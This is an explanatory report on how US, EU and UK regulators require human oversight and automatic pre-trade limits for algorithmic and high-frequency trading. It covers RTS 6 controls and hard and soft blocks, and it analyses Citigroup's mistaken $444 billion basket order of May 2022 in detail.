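# Human oversight of high-frequency and algorithmic trading: what regulators require and whether it can be enforced

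## Automated orders and what human oversight can mean

In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. A pension fund's broker may use an algorithm to spread one large share purchase over an afternoon, while a firm trading its own money may use one to quote prices in thousands of options and revise them many times a second. Professional trading without algorithms is now an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that depends on very low latency, meaning a very short time between an event, such as a price change, and the arrival of the firm's resulting order at the exchange. It produces large numbers of orders and cancellations.

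Automation also brings its own kind of accident, in which a faulty program sends thousands of wrong orders before anyone notices. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its main rule on the subject, gives the example of an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to detect the problem, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Regulators want people to oversee such systems, but it is hard to say what a person can usefully do about a machine that acts faster than anyone can read, and then to make firms do it.

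### The path of an order

Suppose a seller at Eurex, the derivatives exchange of Germany's Deutsche Börse, lowers the price of a share-index future, and a trading firm's algorithm responds by buying. The exchange publishes the new price in a packet of market data. The firm receives the packet on a server in the exchange's data centre, an arrangement known as co-location. The firm's strategy, which may be a program or a specially configured chip, reads the packet and either does nothing or composes an order. The order goes to the firm's gateway, which checks it against preset limits and sends it out.

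If the firm is a member of the exchange, it sends the order straight there. Otherwise it has to trade under a broker's membership, which EU law calls direct electronic access. The order usually runs through the broker's systems, but under "sponsored access" it bypasses them and goes directly to the exchange. Before 2010 some American brokers let clients do this with no checks, so a broker could be unaware of trading under its own name, as the SEC noted. In every case the order crosses the exchange's network, enters through a gateway and reaches the matching engine, the program that holds waiting orders and pairs buyers with sellers.

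Exchanges know the timing of their part of this path to the nanosecond (a billionth of a second), and Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives detailed figures. Public figures for the firm's part come from benchmarks and vendors. STAC, which runs speed tests for the trading industry, timed a system from the last bit of market data it needed to the first bit of the order it sent. Exegy (2024), which built the system with the chipmaker AMD, announced the result as a record. That test contains hardly any trading logic. A strategy that runs a small neural network takes longer, and a reply posted under NVIDIA's *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets* cites an audited result from April 2026. The figures for the limit check are older claims by one vendor, which the trade publication WatersTechnology reported in *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified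 Ultra-Fast FPGA* and *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE*, and newer hardware may well be faster.

| Step | Time in microseconds (millionths of a second) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Market data travels to a co-located server | about 2 | Deutsche Börse |
| Fastest hardware turns data into an order | 0.0139 | STAC |
| Small neural network computes a response | under 2, in 99 cases of 100 | NVIDIA forum |
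| Firm or broker checks the order against limits | under 0.06 to under 0.5 | WatersTechnology |
| Order travels to the exchange | about 2 | Deutsche Börse |
| Exchange's gateway passes it to the matching engine | about 12 | Deutsche Börse |
| A person presses a key when a light comes on | 200,000 to 250,000 | usual laboratory range |

The machine's steps take less than 20 microseconds in total, even with the neural network. More than ten thousand orders could go through those steps one after another in the time a person takes to react to a light. Judging an order is much harder than reacting to a light and takes seconds, because someone has to read the security, price and quantity and compare them with the market.

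Deutsche Börse measured 2,787 nanoseconds as the shortest interval its equipment allows between a packet of market data and the order responding to it. In the most active products, around ten firms respond in under 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own machines account for at most 43 of them. Some firms start transmitting an order before the packet that prompted it has fully arrived. The price and quantity can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after the first bit, but flags near the front of the packet indicate what kind of event it reports, such as a trade. If the event is of no interest, the firm can still redirect the partly sent message to an address where the exchange discards it. In these cases, there is no finished order for a person to review before transmission begins.

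The volume of requests is another obstacle to having people approve each one. Deutsche Börse's *T7 Latency Performance Updates* (2025) reports that the group's trading system received 1.25 billion requests on 7 April 2025 and that input peaked at 201,000 a second on 5 June. Approving the April requests would take about 43,000 clerks, each approving one a second for an eight-hour day.

These numbers describe the fastest algorithmic trading, but much of it is slow. An algorithm that spreads a purchase over an afternoon may send one order a minute, and a trader could approve each one. EU law accordingly treats high-frequency trading as a special case of algorithmic trading. The definition, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reproduces in its Handbook under *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, has three elements: infrastructure meant to minimise latency, such as co-location;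 a system that initiates, generates, routes or executes orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders"; and a high rate of messages within the day. An implementing regulation sets that rate at an average of at least two messages a second in one instrument, or four a second across a whole venue, well below the peaks at Eurex.

### Four places for a person

The most direct form of oversight is to have a person approve each order before it is sent, which engineers call a human in the loop. The delay makes the firm miss trades, and it can also make trading more dangerous. Deutsche Börse lists higher latency as a source of risk because a firm then takes longer to withdraw orders as well as to place them. If a market maker (a firm that continuously offers to buy and to sell) needed approval for each cancellation, others could trade at its outdated prices while it waited. A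 trader who had to approve hundreds of routine orders an hour would also probably stop reading them.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. This removes the delay but lets the first errors through. If an alert employee stopped the SEC's malfunctioning algorithm after five seconds instead of two minutes, 5,000 orders worth $30 million would already have reached the market. Watching limits the size of an accident, and it is the only one of the four arrangements in which someone may recognise an unforeseen fault as it happens.

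People can also oversee automated orders by setting limits in advance. A risk manager decides, with time to think, how large an order may be or how far its price may stray from the market. An automatic check then applies those limits to every order in a fraction of a microsecond, so nobody has to make decisions at the machine's speed. This works only if someone has foreseen the kind of error and chosen a sensible limit, and a generous limit will still allow a good deal of damage.

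Finally, a named person can be accountable for the result. This is meant to give someone with authority over budgets and staff a personal reason to make sure that the limits are sensible and that the people watching understand what they see, although it does not itself stop any order.

### Who the regulators are and what they require

In the United States the SEC oversees trading in shares, options and other securities. Its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, took effect in 2011 and applies to brokers with access to an exchange, including when they trade with their own money. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, examines and disciplines brokers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which the Market Access Rule does not cover. The CFTC works largely through the futures exchanges. Principles it adopted in 2020 require them to apply their own risk controls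 to electronic orders.

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, covers algorithmic trading in Article 17, and a second regulation, RTS 6, sets detailed requirements for trading firms. Both have applied since January 2018. National authorities, such as the AFM in the Netherlands, supervise the firms and impose penalties, while ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, tries to keep their practice consistent. The United Kingdom kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The FCA supervises conduct there, and the PRA, the arm of the Bank of England responsible for the soundness of banks and the largest investment firms, has its own algorithmic trading rules for the firms it covers.

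None of these regimes requires a person to approve each order, and US practice instead relies on automated checks. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) gives the views of the agency's staff and does not have the force of a rule. The staff accept purely manual checks only where no electronic system plays any part before the trade, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person. If two people negotiate a trade face to face on the exchange floor and then key it into a system for execution, the broker must still run automated checks at that point, because human decisions do not replace them. In the EU, MiFID II regulates high-frequency trading without banning it, and defines it partly by the absence of human approval for individual orders.

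People still make case-by-case decisions when a control blocks an order or a limit is reached, and these exceptions are few enough for them to handle. RTS 6 requires a procedure for orders that the firm still wants to send after a control has blocked them. SEC staff allow a broker to raise a credit limit that has just been reached if the broker follows its supervisory procedures and records the reasons.

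Every regime relies most on limits set in advance. The SEC wrote that effective financial controls "must be automated and applied on a pre-trade basis", but left the broker to choose the thresholds. People still have to make that choice, and the broker should be ready to show its regulator why it picked a given threshold and how it meaningfully limits the broker's exposure. ESMA expects trading, risk management and compliance staff to set the limits together, with support from IT, so that the people who profit from a loose limit do not choose it alone.

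The EU is more explicit than the US about real-time monitoring. RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor all algorithmic trading in real time. ESMA adds that the head of the trading desk does not count as independent, and that an IT department lacks the standing to challenge a trader. The American rule requires that surveillance staff receive reports of executed trades immediately, but the SEC did not require them to look for manipulation immediately and asked only for timely surveillance. In the SEC staff's view, a broker must be able to monitor and adjust its own controls in real time.

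The regimes also differ over who is accountable. In the US, a broker's chief executive must certify every year that the firm's controls comply with the rule, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule* guidance covers the periodic tests that support this certification. In the EU, a firm's risk function prepares an annual self-assessment, which senior management approves. The UK also holds key individuals personally accountable through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which the FCA has expressly linked to algorithmic trading.

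RTS 6 relies on senior managers and control staff inside the firm, rather than constant outside supervision, because supervisors lack the resources to scrutinise every firm's systems, as *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* points out. The study is based on interviews in 2021 with 19 practitioners, including three regulators, recruited through the author's professional contacts, so it may well flatter the industry. It found that most of their firms had made a real effort to comply, but that some practitioners knew little about algorithms or coding. The main threats to the controls it identifies are failings of the people on whom the rules rely: fatigue, complacency, cost pressure, reliance on outside expertise and generously set limits.

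### The legal definition and a trader's approval

In the EU and the UK, RTS 6 applies to a firm only if its activity counts as algorithmic trading. The definition, which the FCA's *algorithmic trading* entry adopts from MiFID II, has two conditions. A computer algorithm must automatically determine individual parameters of orders, such as whether to initiate the order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it after submission. There must also be "limited or no human intervention". The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them or process completed trades.

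Requiring a trader to click to release each order does not take the trading outside RTS 6, according to ESMA's briefing of February 2026. A firm might argue that the click makes human intervention more than limited, so the second condition is not met. But a computer has still determined parameters of the order, and trading falls outside the definition only if a person determines all of them.

ESMA's reading has good support in binding law. Under a separate EU regulation, whose UK text appears in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, a system counts as having no or limited human intervention if it makes decisions "at any of the stages of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders". A system that makes the earlier decisions therefore still qualifies when a person makes the final click. On this reading, however, the words about human intervention exclude almost nothing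 by themselves, and a firm could use that to challenge it.

The briefing itself would not bind such a firm, and national authorities can depart from it without explaining why, but firms can use it to see what a supervisor is likely to expect. ESMA issued it to bring national supervisors' approaches closer together after a joint review in 2024 found that firms' pre-trade controls were often divergent and "not always robust". That review followed a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022. The briefing has no official standing in the UK, although the definition and Article 18 are the same there. American brokers face no such dispute, because the Market Access Rule covers orders that a trader types as well as those that a computer generates.

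In a simple case, a program compares the shares of two oil companies and displays a message that one looks unusually cheap. A trader reads it, decides to buy 5,000 shares at no more than €31.20, types in the order and sends it to an exchange. This is not algorithmic trading, because the computer only informed the trader and set none of the order's parameters, although ESMA still expects the firm to have basic controls against erroneous orders. If the trader instead gives the order to an algorithm that chooses when to buy, the execution is algorithmic and RTS 6 applies. The same should be true if the message arrives with the price and quantity already filled in and the trader only presses "send".

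In the second case, a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares. An algorithm splits this parent order into 200 child orders of 500 shares and chooses the time and price of each, and a trader approves them one by one. This is algorithmic trading. The Trade, a trade publication, had already reported an earlier ESMA answer that automated slicing falls within the definition, and the 2026 briefing rules out the argument that the trader's approval changes this. The classification has a practical reason. Suppose the algorithm develops a fault and keeps buying after it has reached 100,000 shares. Each new child order is still for 500 shares at a reasonable price, so a trader who judges each one on its own has no reason to refuse it. An automatic limit on the running total would block the first order that exceeded 100,000.

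## Automatic limits checked before an order is sent

American brokers have had to check their orders against automatic limits since 2011. Until then, some let clients trade without such checks, which the industry called "naked" or unfiltered access. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but had no way to stop them.

When the SEC (2010) adopted the Market Access Rule, it cited a press report that naked access made up an estimated 38% of US share trading. That figure, from the consultancy Aite Group, was uncertain, and one broker told the SEC that estimates ranged from 10% to 38%. Clients liked sponsored access because it was faster, kept their strategies confidential and cost less. Brokers could also pay lower fees by pooling several clients' orders under one membership, because exchanges give volume discounts.

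Some brokers relied on a client's assurance that it had its own controls. The SEC listed several accidents to show the danger. In September 2008 a burst of erroneous orders from a single firm cut Google's share price by as much as 93%. A year later Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limit. The SEC did not specifically blame naked access for either accident, and its rule covers every order a broker sends to a securities exchange, including market makers' quotes.

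### What an American broker has to check

The rule requires a credit threshold for each client and a capital threshold for the broker's own trading. Before sending an order, the broker's system adds it to the client's existing exposure and rejects it if the total would exceed the threshold. The SEC turned down one firm's suggestion to count only completed trades, because a fast algorithm can build up a large exposure in unfilled orders before a count of completed trades would show it.

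The SEC did allow a discount for orders that are unlikely to trade. Suppose a market maker has $50 million of quotes outstanding and its records show that about 2% of them usually trade. Its risk model may then count only $1 million towards the threshold. This is sensible on an ordinary day, but if a fault makes the quotes too generous, rivals will trade against all of them within moments. The discount is therefore least accurate in the kind of accident the threshold is meant to contain. The SEC told brokers to keep monitoring and adjusting their models, but that would not help much in the first minute.

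If a client trades on five exchanges and its broker applies a $1 million limit separately at each, the client could reach $5 million in total. In the SEC's example, the broker instead limits the client to $200,000 at each exchange. The broker cannot then raise the limit at one exchange even if the client has not used its allowance at another, so it has to block a $300,000 order that would keep the client within $1 million overall. To avoid this, the broker needs a system that adds up the client's orders on all exchanges before it sends the next one.

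The rule's other financial check requires the broker's system to reject likely mistakes. These include orders whose price or size is out of line, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Duplicates are hard to recognise because a client that buys 500 shares twenty times in a row may well intend each purchase. The SEC left brokers to set the test based on each client's trading pattern and history.

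Finally, some legal conditions can be met only before an order is sent. The broker's system has to reject an order for a security if an exchange has halted trading in it or the client is not allowed to trade it. Before a short sale, which is a sale of shares the seller does not own, someone must have located shares to borrow. The broker also has to restrict its trading systems to people it has approved.

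### Direct and exclusive control

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of all these checks. The SEC did not want clients to police themselves, however good their technology was. Only the broker can raise a client's limit during the day, and SEC staff have said that it cannot leave control of its checks to an affiliated broker. A client may add stricter limits, but the broker cannot rely on them.

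Instead of building the system itself, the broker can buy the software, run it at a supplier's premises or use an exchange's tools, provided that the supplier is independent of the client and the broker has investigated whether the tools work. The supplier needs a separate instruction from the broker each time it adjusts a limit.

Several firms had argued that exchanges should run some of the checks, since an exchange can treat every order alike. An exchange knows when it has halted a security, but it does not normally see what a client is doing elsewhere, so it cannot judge the client's total exposure. The SEC kept brokers responsible and let exchanges add their own checks. FINRA has nevertheless found firms that let an exchange or other trading venue set their financial thresholds without being involved themselves, and firms that did not understand how a supplier's controls worked.

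The broker with exchange access can hand over control of some regulatory checks by written contract if the client is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. Surveillance for insider trading is one example, because the broker with access may see only one pooled account. It has to investigate the client broker first, and it remains responsible for the result. It cannot hand over the credit thresholds or the checks for mistakes, and SEC staff say it cannot hand over anything to a client broker trading for its own account.

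The other exception is for brokers that exchanges use to pass an order to a rival exchange with a better price, as the SEC's Rule 611 requires. The order has already been through one broker's checks, so the routing broker only has to repeat the checks for mistakes. This exception may soon need new wording, because the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611 on 11 June 2026, as The TRADE's *SEC eyes market structure shake-up with key Regulation NMS amendments* reported. Morrison Foerster's *SEC proposes landmark rollback of core regulation* (2026) lists the Market Access Rule among the rules the SEC would amend to match.

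### The five controls of RTS 6

EU law is more specific about what the checks must measure. Article 15 of RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires five controls. It gives no numbers, so the right-hand column uses made-up ones for an imaginary firm that trades a share priced at €40. In the formulas, p is the order's price, q is the number of shares and r is a reference price, such as the last trade price.

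| Control | Test | Limit at the imaginary firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | r × (1 − c) ≤ p ≤ r × (1 + c) | c = 3% |
| Maximum order value | p × q ≤ V | V = €500,000 |
| Maximum order volume | q ≤ Q | Q = 10,000 shares |
| Message limit | messages in the last second ≤ M | M = 100 |
| Throttle on repeated execution | add 1 to k at each execution; when k reaches K, switch the system off | K = 2,000 |

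A price collar catches misplaced decimal points and orders from algorithms that are no longer following the market price. If its reference price comes from a frozen data feed, the collar may block good orders and pass bad ones. A reference price that follows the market can also let a faulty algorithm push the price up in small steps. If the algorithm keeps buying at 2% above the last trade, every order passes a 3% collar, yet after ten trades the price has risen from €40 to almost €49. Article 15 therefore requires firms to apply collars over a period of time as well as to each order. If the firm compares every order with the price at the start of the period, the collar blocks the second purchase, at about €41.62.

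The formula does not work for a market order, which is an instruction to trade at the best price available, because the order has no price p to compare. FINRA recommends checking such orders for their likely effect on the market, for example by comparing their size with the security's average daily volume. It has also criticised brokers that exempted whole types of aggressively priced orders from their price controls.

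The limits on value and volume each block orders that the other would let through. A value limit of €500,000 would allow an order for five million shares at 10 cents, which could overwhelm the market in a small company's shares. A volume limit of 10,000 shares would allow a €10 million order for a share priced at €1,000. Neither limit would stop a typing error that the SEC describes, in which a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2.00 enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000 and the wrong one has the smaller volume, so only a price collar would stop it.

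The message limit covers new orders, changes and cancellations. It can catch a faulty program that places and cancels the same small order thousands of times. Such a program may never buy a share, and each order would pass the price and size checks. The limit does not protect against a single disastrous order. Messages are also easy to miscount. FINRA has found brokers that did not add up a client's messages across connections and venues, so a client with ten connections could send ten times as many as the broker intended. Because cancellations count, a firm that blocks every message at the limit might be unable to withdraw outdated quotes, so it would be prudent to reserve some capacity for cancellations.

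The throttle is meant to stop loops, in which a program keeps repeating an action that is reasonable in itself. After the strategy has run a set number of times, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on. This is the only one of the five controls for which Article 15 requires a person to decide before trading resumes. The regulation does not specify whether each child order counts as an execution or when the count resets. A high limit lets a loop run longer, while a low one repeatedly interrupts normal trading and may lead the employee to restart the system without checking it.

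Article 15 also requires limits on the firm's total market and credit risk, which serve much the same purpose as the American thresholds. Every order counts towards the limits on price, value, volume and messages as soon as the firm sends it. ESMA expects firms to apply all five to each instrument they trade by algorithm, however small the order, and to include market makers' quotes. A firm may leave one out if it is unsuitable, such as a volume limit where people trade by value, but must justify this in its annual self-assessment.

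### One bad price and one bad total

Suppose the imaginary firm's algorithm should bid €40.10 for 2,000 shares but bids €44.10 because of a corrupted figure. The €88,200 order is well within the limits on value and volume. But the collar allows only prices from €38.80 to €41.20, so the system rejects the order. Without the collar, the firm could have overpaid by up to €8,000.

Now a client asks for 60,000 shares and an employee enters 600,000. The algorithm splits this parent order into 1,200 child orders of 500 shares and sends one every 20 seconds. Each child order is worth about €20,000 and passes every test in the table, including the throttle. In under seven hours the firm buys €24 million of shares instead of €2.4 million.

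According to ESMA's briefing, supervisors expect firms to apply limits on volume or value to the parent order as well as to the child orders. If this firm capped parent orders at 100,000 shares, its system would reject the mistaken order before the algorithm sliced it.

That limit would not stop an algorithm that receives the correct order for 60,000 shares but keeps sending child orders after reaching that total. The throttle would end the loop after 2,000 child orders, by which time the firm would have bought a million shares. ESMA therefore also expects a check on the running total, which would block the 121st child order. This check cannot replace the limit on the parent order, because it compares the running total with the number the employee entered. If the employee mistakenly enters 600,000, the check will let all 600,000 shares through.

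ESMA does not explain how to count child orders that the algorithm cancels and sends again. Adding up every order ever sent would stop a healthy algorithm long before it had finished. A more workable test would be:

shares already bought + shares in open orders + shares in the new order ≤ size of the parent order

Even when the total is right, the child orders can push the price up as they go. FINRA recommends a check for this. A broker that splits up a large market order can record the market price at the time of the first child order and use it as the benchmark for the ones that follow over a short period. This reveals a price drift that no single child order would show.

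### Hard blocks

A limit achieves little if traders can override it, so ESMA says that firms must implement the Article 15 controls as hard blocks, which allow no override. It recommends adding soft blocks, which warn the trader but let the order through on confirmation. Article 15 does not use the term "hard block", but it requires collars that "automatically block or cancel" orders, which is difficult to reconcile with letting a trader override the limit by confirming the order.

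ESMA says, for example, that a mechanism is not a hard block if it holds an order only until the trader or the trading desk overrides it. The trader also may not get around the limit by changing its settings or splitting the blocked order into pieces small enough to pass. This makes sense because a trader who has just entered 600,000 shares believes the number is right, and colleagues on the same desk have the same deadline and perhaps the same bonus pool. Risk management and compliance, which help to set the limits, should also take part in any later change. ESMA wants firms to write the limit into the algorithm itself where possible.

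Sometimes the blocked order is correct. If the client does want 600,000 shares, Article 15 allows the firm to release that specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The limit still applies to the next order. ESMA's briefing seems slightly stricter, since it says traders should not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit itself. A firm that released a single order under the Article 15 procedure would have a good defence, because only the regulation is binding.

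Firms still choose their own limits, and one could set a hard block so high that it never stops an order. ESMA expects firms to document how they arrived at each limit, with quantitative data, and to take into account the type of algorithm and how easily the instrument trades. An order for 10,000 shares is trivial in a large company but may equal a week's trading in a small one. Firms should also record how often each control stops an order. If a control never does, it may be far too loose or the firm may make few mistakes, so a reviewer would have to compare the limit with the firm's usual orders.

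ESMA also considers it good practice, where feasible, for firms to measure the effect of their orders during the day and adjust the limits accordingly. This keeps the limits up to date, but if a faulty algorithm is causing volatility, limits that widen with volatility will constrain it less.

### Clients and suppliers

A firm that offers direct electronic access in the EU has to check its clients' orders itself, so naked access is not allowed there either. ESMA expects the provider to run its own controls on every order, separate from any the client has, and to base them on the credit and risk limits it has given that client. The provider may get the tools from a supplier or a trading venue, but only it may set or change the limits. It also has to vet clients before taking them on.

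Who is responsible for a breach depends on the client. A client that is an authorised investment firm and trades by algorithm must itself comply with RTS 6, and its national authority supervises it, but the provider is still responsible for ensuring that it complies. If the client is not an investment firm under MiFID II, the provider alone is responsible for compliance.

The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* also requires trading venues to run their own price collars and their own limits on order value and volume. An order may therefore pass through controls run by the client, the provider and the venue. By contrast, the SEC requires only the broker with access to the exchange to run the checks, to avoid unnecessary duplication. Extra layers are useful when they fail for different reasons. If all three compare the order with the same wrong reference price, they will probably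 fail in the same way.

In the EU, as in the US, a firm that outsources remains responsible. If it buys an algorithm or trades through a supplier's platform, it is still responsible for setting up, calibrating and testing the controls. If it cannot meet some technical requirements because it does not run the system, it can have the supplier commit to them by contract. But ESMA does not want firms to accept the supplier's limits unchanged, because the supplier does not know how much risk the firm is willing to take. The firm should also be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

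Some firms outsource risk management, often to another company in the same group. ESMA still expects someone inside the firm to help set the limits from a risk perspective, and regards a firm without this function as in breach of MiFID II. Without this requirement, the traders in a small subsidiary might be the only people there who understand what the limits are for.

### What supervisors have found

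ESMA's briefing followed a common supervisory action, a joint review in which national authorities examine the same question at the firms they supervise. The authorities had first sent questionnaires to a sample of firms after the Nordic flash crash of May 2022, which a Citigroup trader's mistaken order set off. ESMA (2024) announced the fuller investigation on 11 January 2024, and the authorities carried it out that year. CMS, a law firm, dates the action to 2022 in its note *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, perhaps confusing it with the crash or the questionnaires.

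The authorities looked at how firms calibrated the controls, how they used hard and soft blocks, and how these fitted with credit and risk limits. They also examined who monitored the controls and what happened when a firm outsourced its trading to a country outside the EU. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reported in July that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, and that the weaknesses lay in how firms implemented and governed the controls.

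ESMA gave no figures for how many firms fell short or by how much. But its briefing explains that a limit the desk can override is not a hard block and that checking child orders alone is not enough, which suggests that some firms had assumed otherwise.

The FCA has found similar problems in the UK. On 21 August 2025 it published a review of principal trading firms, which trade with their own money (Charles Russell Speechlys, *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*). According to CMS's *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, most of these firms understood RTS 6 well, but compliance varied significantly even after allowing for differences in size and complexity. In November 2026 the FCA also told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls, among other things, after failures that had led to unintended trading positions and undetected gaps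 in monitoring (Jakubowski, 2026, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*).

In the United States, fifteen years after the Market Access Rule took effect, FINRA still finds brokers whose thresholds are unreasonable for their business or who cannot justify the thresholds they chose. FINRA lists its findings without indicating how common each one is. Some brokers had no adequate procedure for approving changes to a client's limit during the day or for ensuring that temporary increases were reversed. If a broker raises a client's limit from $1 million to $10 million for one large trade and never lowers it, a faulty algorithm could later spend up to $10 million before the limit stops it.

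## Warnings that a trader can override

The soft block is the only common control that routinely requires a human decision. It warns the trader, for example, that an order is unusually large, and holds the order until the trader cancels it or sends it anyway.

Firms want soft blocks because a hard limit has to allow the largest order they might intend to place. The imaginary firm with the €500,000 limit might mostly send orders of about €20,000. If a trader typed an extra zero, the resulting €200,000 order would still be well within the limit. The firm could lower its hard limit to €100,000, but risk managers would then have to review every intended order above that size. With a soft limit of €100,000, the trader would catch the extra zero if they read the warning, and could confirm each intended larger order with one click.

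People may also find ways around a limit that is too strict. Some American guidance used to recommend that hospital software let doctors open only one patient's record at a time, to stop them entering orders for the wrong patient. According to *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, a randomised trial and several other studies found that the restriction did not reduce such errors. Staff reported risky workarounds, such as using a colleague's log-in. When a tight hard limit blocks a genuine order, a trader has a similar temptation to get around it.

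ESMA wants soft blocks to measure the same things as the hard blocks, at lower thresholds, and to alert monitoring staff as well as the trader before the order goes out. Ideally, risk management and compliance help choose the thresholds, but a firm may leave the choice to the trading desk if it trains the traders.

### The Citigroup order of 2 May 2022

The mistaken order behind the flash crash of May 2022 passed through a soft block. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), which set out the penalties against Citigroup's London trading company, describe the events almost minute by minute.

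On a UK bank holiday, a trader on Citigroup's Delta One desk, which deals in products that track indices, set out to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. A client had asked to sell 24,800 futures on the MSCI World, an index of shares worldwide. That trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in those shares, and the basket would hedge part of the European exposure. A spreadsheet tool that could build the basket was unavailable, so the trader used the desk's order system, PTE, directly.

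At 08:48 the team that monitored algorithmic orders from Citigroup's own desks handed that work to another desk because of staff leave. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so PTE created 349 share orders worth $444 billion in total.

The trader did check the size. PTE has a field that multiplies the number of units by the index's last closing price, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million, saw that figure and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

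At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible. Reading them all would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling down. A warning at the bottom of the list concerned the whole basket, which exceeded a soft limit of $100 million. Because of the missing price, the warning gave no amount and read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". Wave notional is Citigroup's term for the total value of a basket.

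A second pop-up then required final confirmation. Hard blocks had already removed some of the orders, and the pop-up showed that 291 remained, worth about $196 billion in total. The trader clicked "OK".

The orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system. From 08:56:40 it sold the shares using an algorithm that spreads each order over the day to match the usual pattern of trading. Within six seconds CitiSmart had produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The covering desk did not escalate them. Less than five minutes later, the MSCI index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The covering desk was answering clients' questions about the fall, and was calling Citigroup's trading desks and checking newswires to find the cause.

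At 09:07 the trader opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a positive exposure of $1.075 billion, but the system showed a negative exposure of $800 million, mostly in European shares and growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, discovered the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries and lost $48 million. A separate monitoring team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later. Two regulators later fined the company a total of £61.6 million.

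### Where the $444 billion went

The FCA's notice traces the basket through Citigroup's systems.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| PTE's hard blocks stop | 58 | $248bn |
| PTE passes to CitiSmart | 291 | $196bn |
| CitiSmart rejects because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| CitiSmart starts to process | 284 | $189bn |
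| CitiSmart suspends after selling has begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders still active when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6bn |

The FCA's press statement (2024) gives the blocked amount as $255 billion, which is the $248 billion that PTE stopped plus the $7 billion that CitiSmart rejected. The $1.4 billion of completed sales has no row of its own because CitiSmart sold some shares under 283 of the 284 orders, including those it later suspended. Subtracting $163 billion from $189 billion leaves $26 billion rather than $24.6 billion, probably because the FCA deducted the $1.4 billion of completed sales.

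The PRA's notice counts 65 hard blocks among the 711 warnings, whereas the FCA's notice counts 58 blocked orders. PTE had separate hard limits on an order's value and its number of shares, so a few orders probably exceeded both and produced two warnings each.

The PRA also refers to 234 suspension alerts, although CitiSmart suspended 242 orders. The alerts concerned orders that broke a limit on the rate of messages. A different control, which reacts to price moves, suspended eight orders, which would explain the difference. But both regulators attribute the suspensions to four controls, so the match may be a coincidence.

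### The controls that failed

Citigroup never introduced the most important control, a hard block on the total value of a basket, for its European desk. Its Delta One desk in New York had had one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022. Both regulators concluded that this block would have stopped the whole basket.

The European desk did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each share in a basket, so a basket of 349 shares could be worth almost $700 billion without breaching it. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. Another hard block, at 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, covered orders sent directly to an exchange but not those sent through CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that this block, too, would have stopped every order if it had covered them.

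Once selling had begun, CitiSmart could suspend trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had widened the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The 5% limit would have suspended more, though only after prices had fallen by 5%.

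The people watching had enough information to recognise the error. CitiSmart's alerts were visible within seconds, and according to the PRA the monitoring screen showed that they came from a single desk and trader. But the covering desk normally looked after clients' orders and didn't monitor suspensions for Citigroup's own desks. The team it was covering for was short-staffed, with one post vacant for a year. The separate monitoring team used a system that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, so it missed most of the value at stake.

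A defender of Citigroup's controls could argue that they gave the trader time to act. The controls stopped or suspended $418 billion of the basket, or 94%, and the algorithm released the rest slowly. The trader recognised the problem and ended it before 1% of the basket had traded.

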